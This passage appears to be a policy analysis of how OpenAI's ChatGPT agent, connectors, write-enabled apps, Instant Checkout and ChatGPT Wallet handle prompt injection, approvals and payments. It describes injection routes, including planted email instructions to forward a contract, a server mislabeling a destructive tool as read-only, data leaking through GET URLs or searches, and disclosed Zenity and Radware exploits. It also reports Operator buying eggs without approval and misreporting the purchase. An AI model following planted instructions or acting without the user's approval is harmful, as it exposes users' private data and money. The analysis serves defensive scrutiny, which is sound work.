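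Reliable confirmations also make the weaker refusals less dangerous. If a planted instruction led the agent to begin a transfer, the agent would almost certainly ask the user before completing it, so the user could stop it. But a user who had requested the transfer would approve it. OpenAI trained the agent to refuse such requests because it considered them too risky even with the user's consent.

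Confirmations protect less against data theft, which may not involve anything that looks like a purchase or a message. OpenAI manually tested the agent on eight tasks in which it might share sensitive data by mistake, and the agent passed all eight. With so few tests, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 30 percent.

### The case for releasing it

The exfiltration scores measure the model alone, but an attack on the product also had to get past OpenAI's automated monitors and filters. OpenAI had published a recall figure for Operator's injection monitor in January, but it published none for ChatGPT agent's monitors.

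The share of attacks that would succeed depended heavily on the new monitors. Operator's monitor had caught 79 percent of attacks in one red-teaming session before OpenAI updated it. If the new monitors did equally well, about 7 percent of the active exfiltration attempts would have succeeded (0.33 × 0.21 ≈ 0.07). If they caught 99 percent, only about 0.3 percent would have. Both rough estimates assume that the monitors and the model fail independently, which is optimistic because an attack disguised well enough to get past one may also get past the other.

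OpenAI could also update the monitors quickly when it learned of a new attack, without retraining the model. Before the launch, it had its own staff and several cybersecurity organizations attack the agent, concentrating on injections that could steal data. OpenAI withheld the details of these attacks and the resulting fixes to avoid helping future attackers. That is a good reason to keep the methods secret, but OpenAI could have published how many attacks the testers found and how many still worked at launch.

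OpenAI published figures for biological misuse. As a precaution, it treated the agent as having "High" biological and chemical capability under its Preparedness Framework, six months after rating Operator low on biological threats. The framework therefore required safeguards that sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven universal attacks, each a single method for getting around the safeguards on many different requests, and OpenAI patched all seven. The research organization FAR.AI found three partial vulnerabilities in 40 hours of testing.

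These tests concerned users who want help making a weapon, so the results provide little evidence about whether a stranger could use a web page to steal someone's email. The bug bounty that OpenAI launched with the agent had the same limitation. OpenAI's launch post said the bounty was meant to find and fix "real-world risks", but the system card describes a program that invited selected researchers to submit jailbreaks of the biological safeguards. The AI Agent Index also lists a separate OpenAI bug bounty that was not specific to the agent.

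OpenAI's rapid remediation team had the somewhat broader task of assessing and fixing universal jailbreaks and "other vulnerabilities" in the agent, using reports from social media as well as the bounty. But most of the sources OpenAI listed for the team were again about biological risk.

FAR.AI warned that the biological safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which could make the monitoring a single point of failure. It still found the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way. The defenses against injection seem to have relied on monitoring too, given how often the model failed the exfiltration tests without it.

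The release was therefore easiest to justify for people who gave the agent little access. If they used no connectors or logins, an attacker had little to steal, and the agent reliably asked before spending money. For someone who connected Gmail and Google Drive, safety depended much more on monitors whose performance OpenAI had not published.

The AI Agent Index found no known incidents involving the agent. This is mildly reassuring, but a successful theft could easily go unnoticed.

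### Three limits that OpenAI might revisit

OpenAI wrote at the end of its launch post that it would continue to "adjust the amount of oversight required from the user". It said in the system card that it might revisit three launch limits: watch mode, restrictions on the terminal, and the decision to disable memory.

Once watch mode came on, it stayed on for the rest of the task. OpenAI said that any change would depend on its work on other safeguards and on what it learned from deployment. But it did not specify what results it would need, such as a certain monitor recall or rate of successful attacks, before letting users leave.

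The terminal could make only GET requests, which ask a server for a file, and only to download images or certain datasets, such as official government data. This made it harder for a planted instruction to make the agent upload a user's files with a single command. Stolen data might still leave through the terminal, because the address in a GET request can contain it. The agent could also still open addresses in its browsers. The restriction also prevented users from having code in the terminal send its results to another online service.

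ChatGPT's memory stores details from a user's earlier conversations. OpenAI disabled it in the agent so that a prompt injection could not extract those details. With memory on, a malicious web page that the agent visited while booking a hotel, for example, might have obtained a medical problem the user had mentioned months earlier. Disabling memory meant that users had to repeat preferences they had already given ChatGPT. OpenAI did not say under what conditions it would change this limit or the terminal restrictions.

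### What happened to the three limits

OpenAI's release notes do not show that it loosened watch mode or the limits on the terminal, or that it turned on memory for the agent. The agent's own notes contain only two entries, for the launch and for the addition of Enterprise and Edu customers. The *ChatGPT release notes*, which cover the whole product, record none of these changes through October 2026.

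This is weak evidence that nothing changed, because both sets of notes are incomplete. The general notes omit the agent's launch, and neither set includes the date it became available in the European Economic Area, although OpenAI eventually released it in every country where it offers ChatGPT.

The evidence that restrictions survived is strongest for watch mode. The agent's help page, which OpenAI kept online after withdrawing the product, still lists a watch mode that requires supervision "on certain sites". The page doesn't name the sites, so OpenAI could have shortened the list without changing the description. It doesn't mention the terminal restrictions.

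The evidence on whether the agent could use memory is contradictory. The AI Agent Index notes that OpenAI disabled memory at launch, but it also lists access to chat history and stored memories among the agent's features. That entry may describe ChatGPT in general. The question became more important as OpenAI expanded what memory could draw on. By May 2026, ChatGPT could use past chats, saved files and a connected Gmail account to personalize its answers for Plus and Pro users. OpenAI did not specify in the release notes whether a malicious page could reach all of this through the agent.

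OpenAI has explained such changes elsewhere. In September 2026, it loosened the default permission for new health connections so that ChatGPT no longer asked before each use of the data. OpenAI said it did this because more than 70 percent of the feature's users had already chosen that setting. The figure measures users' preferences rather than the change's safety, but the explanation at least lets outsiders see what OpenAI changed and why.

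According to the release notes, the agent gained access to more data on October 13, 2025, when OpenAI introduced a Slack connector that worked in agent mode and could bring in a user's channels and direct messages. Slack messages are private data, but other people write them, so they can also contain planted instructions. OpenAI could therefore increase the agent's exposure to prompt injection without changing any of the three limits.

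The notes also list one new restriction, Lockdown Mode, which any logged-in user could turn on from June 4, 2026. It restricted agent mode, live browsing and deep research. Because it was optional, the agent's default limits did not change. Five weeks later, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Work, the agent's successor.

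## Connectors, apps and developer mode: from reading data to changing it

In July 2025, ChatGPT agent could use a Gmail connector to find an email that needed an answer, but not to send the answer. The user had to log in to Gmail in the agent's browser, using takeover mode, and the agent then wrote the reply by clicking and typing. Over the following year, OpenAI removed the need for the browser for many services. By April 2026, ChatGPT could send email from a shared Outlook mailbox, create Google documents and open tickets in Jira, a project-tracking program.

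OpenAI first made it easier for ChatGPT to read users' data. *ChatGPT Business* (2026), a set of OpenAI release notes, records that Gmail and Google Calendar became available in ordinary chats on August 25, 2025. Once a user had connected them, ChatGPT consulted them automatically when they seemed relevant, so the user no longer had to select them each time. ChatGPT could now use private email to answer a question about a trip, even if the user hadn't mentioned email.

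### How a tool call works

Many of the newer connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which AI systems call outside tools and data sources. The company behind a connector runs an MCP server, a program that receives requests from ChatGPT and carries them out. If a user asks ChatGPT to schedule a meeting, for example, the call works like this:

1. The server gives ChatGPT a list of its tools. Each tool has a name, such as "create_event", a description of what it does, and a list of the arguments it needs, such as a time and the guests' addresses.
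2. The model reads these descriptions along with the user's request, picks a tool and fills in the arguments.
3. ChatGPT checks whether the call needs approval. If it does, ChatGPT shows the user the proposed action and waits.
4. ChatGPT sends the call to the server, which creates the event using the access the user granted when connecting the account.
5. The server returns a result. The model reads it and either answers the user or makes another call.

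The descriptions in the first step influence what the model does. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode* advises developers to include "Use this when…" guidance so that the model picks the right tool among similar ones. A server can also send general instructions, such as the order in which to use its tools. A dishonest developer could write a description that attracts requests meant for a different app.

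The result in the last step can also carry planted instructions, for example in the text of an email that the tool fetches.

### Why a tool call is harder to supervise than a click

An agent creating the same event in a browser has to open the calendar, find the date, type the details and save them, and it takes a new screenshot after each action. A user who is watching has several chances to notice a mistake. A tool call creates the event in one request. It is faster, and the model can't misread a button or a long string on the screen, as Operator often did. But the user sees nothing between the approval and the finished event, and if the call needs no approval, the user may see only the model's account of what it did.

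In developer mode, users can expand each call to inspect its full input and output. Both appear as JSON, a structured text format that most people who aren't programmers can't read easily. Watch mode doesn't help users check these calls either, because it covers only pages in the agent's browser.

Approval also depends partly on how the server describes its tools. MCP lets a server attach a label called "readOnlyHint" to a tool that changes nothing. ChatGPT treats every tool without the label as a write action, which by default needs the user's confirmation. This protects users when a developer forgets the label. But ChatGPT relies on the label when it is there, so a server could mark a tool that deletes files as read-only and avoid the confirmation.

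Even an action that only reads data sends something out, because the server receives the arguments. If the model searches an outside database for a customer's name and medical condition, the owner of that database learns both. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* reports that OpenAI advises administrators against allowing either read or write actions in untrusted apps for members who use Lockdown Mode. In trusted apps, OpenAI considers write actions riskier when many people can see the result, or when administrators can't tell who can see it.

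### Who got write access, and on what terms

OpenAI introduced write access through several releases with different approval rules.

| Release | Who could use it | What needed approval | Whether anyone could waive approval | OpenAI's warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer mode, September 2025 | Plus and Pro users on the web, then Business, Enterprise and Edu workspaces | Every write action, by default | Yes, for one tool until the end of a conversation | "Powerful but dangerous" |
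| Apps SDK, October 2025 | All logged-in users by December, with regional exceptions | Every write action | OpenAI's December 2025 help article lists no way to do so | Connect only to servers you trust |
| Write actions in ordinary apps, from December 2025 | Paid plans, starting with Jira | Every write action at first, and "important actions" by default from June 2026 | Yes, for some apps and accounts | Allowing all actions carries "elevated risk" |
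| Workspace agents, April 2026 | Business, Enterprise, Edu and Teachers plans | Every write action, by default | Yes, the agent's builder could | Other people may be able to act through the builder's account |

Developer mode came first. *OpenAI Adds Full MCP Tool Support in ChatGPT Developer Mode* (Sutter, 2025) reported on September 11 that connectors could now update Jira tickets and start automated workflows. Plus and Pro users could connect their own servers and use read and write tools, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has launched Developer Mode for ChatGPT*. On October 17, OpenAI extended developer mode to organizations, whose administrators could test a connector and then publish it to their colleagues.

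OpenAI's documents are inconsistent about how long individual subscribers kept this access. The December 2025 help article *Developer mode, apps and full MCP connectors in ChatGPT* describes write actions as limited to organizations, with read-only access for Pro users. By June 2026, the developer documentation again listed Plus and Pro as eligible for developer mode. OpenAI may have temporarily withdrawn the permission, or one of the pages may have been wrong.

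The December article also describes a limit that considerably reduced the risk. Agent mode could not use custom connectors at all, and deep research could use them only for reading. OpenAI had designed both to work alone for long stretches, and a planted instruction could not make either one change anything through a custom connector. The new write access worked only in ordinary chats, where a person is usually present and reading the replies.

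OpenAI warned developers about prompt injection, mistaken write actions that could destroy data, and malicious servers that try to steal information. It also let users reduce the number of confirmations by having ChatGPT remember an approval for one tool until the conversation ends or the page is refreshed. OpenAI advises doing this only if the user trusts the application to make further changes unsupervised. But the approval covers later calls to the tool even if their arguments differ, so a trustworthy application will still carry out a harmful call prompted by a planted instruction that the model read after the user gave the approval.

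### From custom connectors to ordinary apps

In October 2025, OpenAI introduced the Apps SDK, a kit for building apps that appear inside a conversation, with their own maps, playlists or slides. Early partners included Canva, Spotify and Zillow. On December 18, OpenAI opened a directory of apps, invited developers to submit theirs for review, and began calling its existing connectors "apps".

Apps can also receive information from ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* explains that an enabled app may use relevant context from the user's conversations and, if memory is on, from stored memories. In OpenAI's example, a user asks Canva for a business flyer, and the app receives the detail, stored in memory, that the user runs a dog-walking business. OpenAI had kept such details from ChatGPT agent at launch. Users choose which apps to enable, but they may not expect an app to receive details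 they gave ChatGPT months earlier.

The first ordinary connector with write access seems to have been Atlassian Rovo, which OpenAI added on December 3, 2025. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026), it could create Jira issues and start workflows, with the user approving each action in the chat. It was open to Plus and Pro subscribers as well as organizations. A batch of connectors that OpenAI had added nine days earlier, including ones for Stripe and Monday.com, could only fetch content.

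On March 13, 2026, OpenAI extended write access to email and calendars by updating its Google and Microsoft apps. The apps could now draft emails, create documents and spreadsheets, and set up meetings. In organizations, these actions stayed off until an administrator enabled them. On April 8, OpenAI added actions for shared Outlook accounts, including sending email on behalf of a shared mailbox and deleting events from a shared calendar.

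OpenAI also updated the Box, Notion, Linear and Dropbox apps in late March. It enabled the new versions automatically for Business customers but left them off for Enterprise and Edu. OpenAI's forum post *Updated Box, Notion, Linear, and Dropbox apps* confirms that ordinary ChatGPT accounts received them too. People with no technical background could now use write access in their file storage, six months after OpenAI had introduced it as a tool for developers who understood the risks.

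### From every change to important changes

In December 2025, ChatGPT asked for confirmation before any action that changed data. On June 8, 2026, OpenAI introduced a new default for organizations, "Important actions", which let ChatGPT read from apps without asking. ChatGPT asked only before an action that could matter beyond the chat, reveal sensitive data or be hard to reverse. Administrators could choose a stricter setting that required confirmation before any change, or one that also required it before reading.

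These criteria closely resemble the ones OpenAI had used for Operator's confirmations. Under the earlier, simpler rule, ChatGPT asked before every write action. Now it has to judge how serious each action is, and if it wrongly treats one as unimportant, it goes ahead without asking the user. OpenAI had published recall figures for Operator's confirmations, but its release note on the new default contains none.

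The change could still make users safer. People who see a prompt for every small edit may stop reading them, and might pay more attention if there were fewer. Whether users are safer overall depends on how often ChatGPT misjudges an action and fails to ask, so OpenAI should have published that error rate with the change.

Personal accounts have a similar default. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT automatically approves low-risk actions unless another setting overrides this. Higher-risk actions may need confirmation, and ChatGPT may deny some of them. OpenAI's examples of actions that can require more review include sending a message, editing a file, changing who can access something and making a purchase.

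Users can also choose "Allow all actions" for some individual apps and accounts, which removes the remaining prompts. OpenAI does not offer this option in the standard setting that covers all of a user's apps. When a prompt appears, some personal users can select "Always allow", but members of a managed workspace can't. Personal users can therefore give up more supervision than workspace members, although they have no security department to help if something goes wrong.

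### The same email through two connectors

Suppose a user has connected an email account and asks ChatGPT which of today's messages need a reply. One message, from a stranger, contains text telling AI assistants to forward the user's latest contract to an outside address. Suppose also that the model fails to recognize the attack and tries to follow the instruction.

With a read-only connector, the model has no tool for sending email, so it can't forward the contract. The attacker can still distort the answer. For example, the message could make ChatGPT report that a supplier has changed its bank details, and the user might then pay the wrong account.

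The contract could also leak through a web search. OpenAI's *Kawalan pentadbir, keselamatan dan pematuhan untuk pemalam dan aplikasi*, the Malay edition of its guide for administrators, says that conversations using apps have "locked-down network access", which is meant to keep data between OpenAI and the connected tools. But OpenAI also says that ChatGPT can use information from apps when it searches the web. The restrictions should make theft harder, but a search query could still reveal part of what the model has read.

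With a write-enabled connector, the model can call the tool for sending email and enter the attacker's address as the recipient. What happens next depends on the approval setting:

- If ChatGPT asks before every change, the user sees a request to email a contract to an unfamiliar address and can refuse it.
- If ChatGPT approves only low-risk actions by itself, the user should see the same request, because OpenAI lists sending an email among the actions that may need review.
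- If the user has allowed all actions for that account, the contract can leave without a prompt.

The attacker could also have ChatGPT copy the contract into a shared document that outsiders can already open, which is less conspicuous than sending an email. ChatGPT would need information about who can see the document to assess the risk of that edit correctly. A write action can also spread the attack. If the model copies a planted instruction into a project ticket, the instruction may later reach a colleague's agent.

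Write access therefore makes new kinds of damage possible, but security researchers had already shown that attackers could steal data without it. In August 2025, researchers at the security company Zenity demonstrated that one poisoned document could make ChatGPT leak secrets from a connected Google Drive. They had reported the flaw to OpenAI, which introduced mitigations. In September 2025, another security company, Radware, disclosed a flaw that OpenAI had already fixed, in which a malicious email could make deep research leak data from a connected Gmail account. In January 2026, Radware described a way around the earlier protections, which OpenAI had blocked in December 2025.

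In each case, OpenAI fixed the vulnerability that researchers had reported. But as the last case shows, fixing one vulnerability doesn't stop the model from following planted instructions, so attackers can look for another.

### Workspace agents and who gives approval

OpenAI introduced workspace agents on April 22, 2026. An employee builds an agent for a repeated task, chooses its apps and shares it with colleagues, who can use it in ChatGPT or Slack. The agent runs in the cloud and can work on a schedule. OpenAI turned the feature on by default for Business customers and left it off for each Enterprise customer until that customer's administrator enabled it.

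By default, a workspace agent asks before every write action. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* explains that the builder can change this to "Never ask" for some apps, or set different rules for particular actions. In a personal account, the owner decides whether to waive approval for an ordinary app, but the builder of a workspace agent waives it for everyone who uses the agent. Those colleagues may not know that it can make changes without asking them.

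Shared accounts make this more serious. A builder can have the agent use each person's own login or a single connection that everyone shares. In Slack, the agent generally needs a shared connection because Slack can't pause a run while each user logs in, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026). If the builder has connected a personal account, people in the channel may be able to read the builder's data or act in the builder's name. OpenAI warns about this and recommends using a service account, which belongs to no individual, and giving it access only to what the agent needs.

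Some of OpenAI's examples would expose an agent to text written by strangers. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a "Product Feedback Router" that monitors Slack, support channels and public forums and turns the feedback into tickets. Anyone can post in a public forum, so the agent reads untrusted text while it has access to internal messages. If the tickets are visible outside the company, the agent also has a way to leak those messages, which completes the lethal trifecta. OpenAI mentions built-in safeguards against prompt injection in the post but gives no test results for them.

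Builders can reduce this risk with what OpenAI calls action constraints. The builder describes a restriction in ordinary language, such as sending email only to addresses at the company's domain. ChatGPT turns it into a rule, which the builder reviews before adding it to the agent. In the example of the stolen contract, this rule should block the email to the attacker even if the builder has turned approvals off.

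An action constraint limits what the agent can ask an app to do but does not filter what the app returns, so the malicious email would still reach the model. For an agent that runs at night, the constraint is still a better safeguard than a confirmation, because it does not depend on a tired employee reading a prompt. It resembles David C's advice to assume the model can be tricked and restrict what it can do. Its main weakness is that the builder has to think of the right constraint in advance.

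### Why OpenAI expanded write access

Developers had asked for connectors that could change data as well as read it. InfoQ's *OpenAI Adds Full MCP Support to ChatGPT Developer Mode* (2025) calls this a "long-requested feature" and notes that ChatGPT's earlier tools had mostly fetched data. If an assistant can find a problem in a company's records but can't correct it, an employee has to correct it by hand. Developers who built on the new interfaces came to depend on them, which would make the permissions harder to withdraw.

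OpenAI argued that much of the important work in an organization involves several people and tools. Its own sales team used a workspace agent to research potential customers and draft follow-up emails. Ankur Bhatt, who works on AI engineering at the software company Rippling, said in OpenAI's launch post that a sales agent now did work that had taken each representative five to six hours a week. This is a customer's estimate in a promotional post, but it is plausible for work that is mostly gathering notes and writing summaries.

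In *Elevated Risk labels*, OpenAI gives a different reason for offering the riskiest settings. It acknowledges that the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address some dangers of connecting AI to networks, especially prompt injection, but argues that some users may accept these dangers and should be able to decide for themselves. This argument is reasonable for a developer who connects a test account to their own server, but weaker for a shared agent, because the builder's choice also exposes colleagues, customers and anyone else whose messages are in the connected accounts.

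OpenAI also excludes features labeled "Elevated risk" from the standard representations and warranties it makes for its generally available services.

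## Instant Checkout, September 2025: buying inside ChatGPT

On September 29, 2025, in the same month that it gave developers write access to connectors, OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout, which let people in the United States buy products without leaving a ChatGPT conversation. According to OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025), the user asked a shopping question, looked at the products ChatGPT found, tapped "Buy", and then confirmed the order, shipping and payment details. OpenAI called the feature a step toward "agentic commerce", but The Stack's *OpenAI launches shopping inside ChatGPT* calls the "agentic" label premature because a person still found the product and clicked the button.

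Operator's users had to take over the browser at a shop's checkout to type in a card number. With Instant Checkout, ChatGPT subscribers could pay with the card OpenAI already had on file, and ChatGPT gave the shop a payment token in place of the card details. Unlike Operator, Instant Checkout was also open to people who used ChatGPT for free.

Instant Checkout offered a much narrower range of products than Operator. At launch, users could buy one item at a time from US sellers on Etsy, a marketplace for handmade and vintage goods. OpenAI said more than a million merchants using Shopify's online shop software were "coming soon".

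### One order, from search to delivery

Instant Checkout used the Agentic Commerce Protocol, an open standard that OpenAI developed with the payments company Stripe. ChatGPT uses it to pass an order and a payment token to a merchant. Suppose a user asks for "gifts for a ceramics lover", one of OpenAI's own examples, and likes a $40 mug:

1. ChatGPT finds the mug on the web or in the merchant's product feed, a catalog that software can read, and shows it with other results. The user taps "Buy".
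2. ChatGPT asks the merchant's server to open a checkout session, a record of the order that contains the item, the buyer's details and the delivery choice.
3. The user gives an address and picks a delivery method. ChatGPT updates the session, and the total with shipping and tax comes to $49.
4. The user checks the order, shipping and payment details and confirms them.
5. ChatGPT obtains a token from a payment company such as Stripe. The token sets the most that the merchant may charge.
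6. ChatGPT sends the token to the merchant, which accepts or declines the order. If it accepts, it charges the $49 through its payment provider.
7. The merchant ships the mug and handles any return or complaint.

Adyen, another payments company, describes a similar sequence in its instructions for merchants. In Adyen's version, the agent can also retrieve the session again, for example to check the current total.

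The token's limits come from what the protocol calls an allowance. The sample request in the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* permits a single payment of up to $100, assuming its figure of 10,000 is in cents. It names one merchant and one checkout session, and sets an expiry date. A request must include at least one risk signal, such as a score for card testing, in which thieves make payments to find out which stolen card numbers still work.

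### What the token prevents

Stripe limited its version of the token to a specific merchant and cart total. If the seller of the mug tried to charge $490, the payment should fail. A thief who stole the token from the seller's server could not spend it at another shop. The Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegated Payment Spec* also makes the payment single-use, so the seller couldn't charge for the same mug twice.

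The token doesn't protect a user who approves a bad purchase. ChatGPT might suggest a mug that isn't dishwasher-safe to someone who asked for one that is. A seller might write a product description designed to make the model recommend the product, which is a form of prompt injection. Or the seller might take the $49 and ship nothing. In all of these cases the token works as intended, because the right merchant receives the right amount.

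An agent that clicks through an ordinary shop site has these problems too, along with several that Instant Checkout avoided.

| What can go wrong | Operator on an ordinary shop site | Instant Checkout |
|---|---|---|
| A purchase without approval | The model may fail to ask | The user has to tap "Buy" and confirm |
| A wrong total | The model may misread the screen | The checkout session supplies the total as data |
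| An excessive charge | The shop has the card number | The token has a maximum amount |
| Reuse of the payment details elsewhere | A thief can use a stolen card number at other shops | The token works for one merchant |
| The wrong product | Possible | Possible, if the user doesn't notice |
| A manipulated recommendation | Possible, through text on web pages | Possible, through web pages or product listings |
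| A dishonest seller | Possible | Possible |

The most important difference, in the first row, is that Instant Checkout made confirmation part of the purchase screen, whereas Operator's model sometimes skipped it. Operator bought Geoffrey Fowler's eggs without his approval. A "Buy" button would have stopped that purchase, and a screen showing the total would have warned him about the fees. A payment token would not have helped, because it would have covered the full bill.

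A required confirmation works only if the user reads it. Goldman (2025), in *How OpenAI and Stripe’s latest move could blow up online shopping*, saw speed as the appeal of shopping within a chat, since a shopper could think of a product and pay for it moments later. Someone who buys that quickly will probably notice if a mug is priced at $490, but could easily miss that it holds only half as much as they wanted.

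Operator used shops' existing websites, so it could try to buy from almost any shop, while Instant Checkout worked only with merchants that had connected their systems to it. Stripe argued that merchants could not realistically maintain a separate connection for every AI agent. It presented the protocol as a way to reach many agents with one integration, though each merchant still had to decide whether that integration was worth building.

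### OpenAI's case for trusting it

In the "Built for trust" section of its launch post, OpenAI said that users explicitly confirm each step, that payment tokens cover only specific amounts and merchants, and that ChatGPT shares only the information the merchant needs to complete the order. These claims describe the design, and the post contains no test results like those OpenAI had published for Operator.

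The design gives users reasonable grounds to trust the payment. A cap on a token is a fixed rule, and testing a language model would do little to show whether a payment company enforces it. OpenAI gives much weaker grounds for trusting the recommendation, which depends on the model's judgment. It could have reported how often ChatGPT got a product's price or size wrong, or how often a misleading listing changed its suggestions.

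OpenAI also had a financial interest in the results, because merchants paid it a small fee on each completed purchase. OpenAI promised that the fee would not influence its product results and that "Instant Checkout items are not preferred". But in the next sentence of the post, it said that when several merchants sell the same product, ChatGPT ranks them on factors that include price, quality, availability and whether Instant Checkout is enabled.

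The two statements are compatible if OpenAI meant that the feature affects which seller appears first but not which product. A shopper might also prefer the seller with the easier checkout. But the ranking could favor a seller that pays OpenAI over a slightly cheaper one that doesn't, and users could not tell how much the feature affected the ranking. OpenAI could have settled the question by publishing how often the top seller was also the cheapest.

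### Who is liable when an order goes wrong

The merchant remains responsible for the sale. The protocol's documentation specifies that OpenAI is not the merchant of record, which is the business that officially sells the goods and charges the card. Merchants process the payment through their own providers, as they would for any other online order. If the mug arrives broken, the buyer complains to the seller and, if that fails, can dispute the charge with the card company.

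The familiar arrangement in which the seller handles returns works well when a mug arrives broken, but less well when ChatGPT makes a mistake. If ChatGPT wrongly tells a buyer that the mug is dishwasher-safe, the seller would presumably have to handle a return over a claim it never made, while OpenAI would have collected its fee for introducing them. Sellers can decline orders, but they can't easily see what ChatGPT told the customer.

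Card companies already have procedures for fraud, and Stripe offered merchants its fraud risk scores even if they used another company to process the payment. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to put PayPal's digital wallet into ChatGPT. The service was to include PayPal's buyer and seller protections, according to Bloomberg's *PayPal Reaches Deal to Put Digital Wallet Into OpenAI’s ChatGPT* (2025). Neither OpenAI nor Stripe gave rates of fraud, disputes or mistaken orders in its launch announcement, though they could not have had much data on the first day.

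### Why OpenAI withdrew Instant Checkout

OpenAI removed Instant Checkout for Shopify merchants and other retailers on March 4, 2026, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*. The feature had lasted just over five months. The Information, a technology news site, first reported the change. The Keyword's *OpenAI drops plan for direct checkout inside ChatGPT* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that Instant Checkout was "transitioning to apps, where purchases can occur more seamlessly."

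OpenAI gave its own explanation three weeks later in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026), writing that the first version "did not offer the level of flexibility that we aspire to provide". The company said it would let merchants use their own checkouts while it concentrated on helping people find products.

The reported difficulties make the vague term "flexibility" easier to understand. Retail Gazette's *OpenAI pivots ChatGPT shopping strategy after Instant Checkout underwhelms* lists problems with signing up merchants, keeping product data accurate, handling baskets of several items and including loyalty schemes. A button that buys one item is of little use to a supermarket customer who wants 20 items and the loyalty points for them.

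Few merchants ever joined. On March 3, the day before the removal, Shopify's president, Harley Finkelstein, told an investor conference that only around a dozen Shopify merchants were selling through AI tools, as reported in Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. Shopify had given Forrester a figure closer to 30, according to *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back*. Even 30 would be only 0.003 percent of the million merchants that OpenAI had announced.

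Sales also seem to have been poor. Daniel Danker, a Walmart executive, told WIRED that conversion, the share of shoppers who buy, was three times lower inside ChatGPT than when ChatGPT sent people to Walmart's website. Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) repeats the figure. This is the best available evidence on demand because it compares two ways of buying from the same retailer. But the shoppers and products may have differed between the two, and Walmart has its own reasons to want customers on its site.

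Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Pivots From Instant Checkout to an App-Based Shopping Model Inside ChatGPT* (2026), an e-commerce newsletter article, puts the conversion rate of the "Buy" button below 1 percent, compared with an industry average of 3 to 4 percent. The comparison is loose, because someone asking a chatbot for gift ideas may be much further from a decision than someone already browsing a shop.

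None of these explanations involves safety. OpenAI did not cite fraud or mistaken purchases as a reason for the change, and merchants complained about control and sales, so it would be wrong to treat the withdrawal as OpenAI tightening its limits after finding a danger. Still, the change reduced ChatGPT's role in handling users' money, because people now completed most purchases on the merchant's own checkout page.

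OpenAI kept the protocol and extended it to product search. Target, Sephora, Best Buy and other large retailers used it to supply their catalogs, and Shopify merchants' products appeared in ChatGPT automatically. A buyer could open a Shopify merchant's store in a browser inside the ChatGPT app and pay there. Walmart launched an app in ChatGPT where customers could link their Walmart accounts, use the company's loyalty program and pay through its own system.

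Apps could bring back payment inside the chat, but few did. In March, only Instacart supported direct checkout in a ChatGPT app, according to Shopifreaks, and Shopify had confirmed that it would not build one. Forrester's *Agentic payments in B2C commerce* found that most merchants with apps seemed to send customers to their own sites to pay. Merchants that had joined Instant Checkout got only a few months of sales from the work of connecting their payment systems.

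### ChatGPT Wallet, November 2026

OpenAI returned to payments on November 13, 2026, with ChatGPT Wallet, this time with an agent doing more of the shopping. The wallet launched through dots, OpenAI's personal AI agents, for a limited group of Pro subscribers in the United States. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) also describes it as a way for agents in ChatGPT Work and Codex, the company's coding agent, to complete purchases.

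The user adds a card once and asks the agent to buy something. Before the agent pays, the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then approves the purchase with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. The payment network then issues a token with its own card number, security code and expiry date (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*). Neither the agent nor the shop receives the real card details.

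This token looks like an ordinary card, so it works with existing checkout pages. Merchants don't need to adopt the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which was one of the obstacles that had limited Instant Checkout. The wallet replaces takeover mode more fully than Instant Checkout did, because an agent can now pay at an ordinary shop without the user typing a card number.

The security check is also stronger than Operator's confirmation because it doesn't depend on the model behaving well. The network issues a payment token only after the user approves, so an agent that tries to pay without asking has no token to use. This would not necessarily have protected Fowler, however. Operator was logged in to a shop where the user had saved a card, and an agent in that position could use the card and bypass the wallet.

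OpenAI records what the user authorized for each purchase. This record should help a user whose agent bought something they didn't approve, but it could count against someone who approved the wrong item without reading carefully. The wallet preserves the card's usual protections for "eligible disputes". OpenAI's launch coverage gives the example of a defective item, which is a much clearer case than an inattentive approval.

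Shops may also refuse the agent. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026) points out that retailers built defenses to stop automated purchases and now have to tell wanted bots from unwanted ones. OpenAI asks merchants to recognize its agents through Web Bot Auth, a method for verifying signed requests from bots. It is also working with fraud-prevention companies, whose systems may mistake a legitimate purchase for fraud and decline it.

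Some companies have chosen to block AI agents from making purchases. Two days before ChatGPT Wallet launched, United Airlines said it would stop agents from booking tickets, and Amazon doesn't let them buy on its platform. Demand is also uncertain. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you* reports that DoorDash and Uber had received relatively few orders from AI agents.

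Users can't always tell when a purchase has failed. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay*, OpenAI warns that approving a payment doesn't mean the merchant has accepted the order, so customers should look for the shop's own confirmation. Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol, the merchant accepts or declines the order in a defined step. An agent on an ordinary website has to work out from the page whether the order went through, and agents can misreport purchases, as Operator did with Fowler's eggs.

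OpenAI says it is starting small to learn from real-world use, the same reason it gave for limiting Operator. CNBC reports that OpenAI isn't taking a share of purchases for now. It therefore has less direct financial reason to steer wallet users toward particular shops than it had with Instant Checkout.

### Purchases without a fresh confirmation

At its launch in November 2026, ChatGPT Wallet requires the user to approve each purchase an agent makes, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Lets AI Agents Make Purchases*. OpenAI set a stricter limit for its personal finance feature, which reads data from users' financial accounts. Gulf News' *Users can track spending, subscriptions and investments inside ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI said ChatGPT would not be able to execute transactions there.

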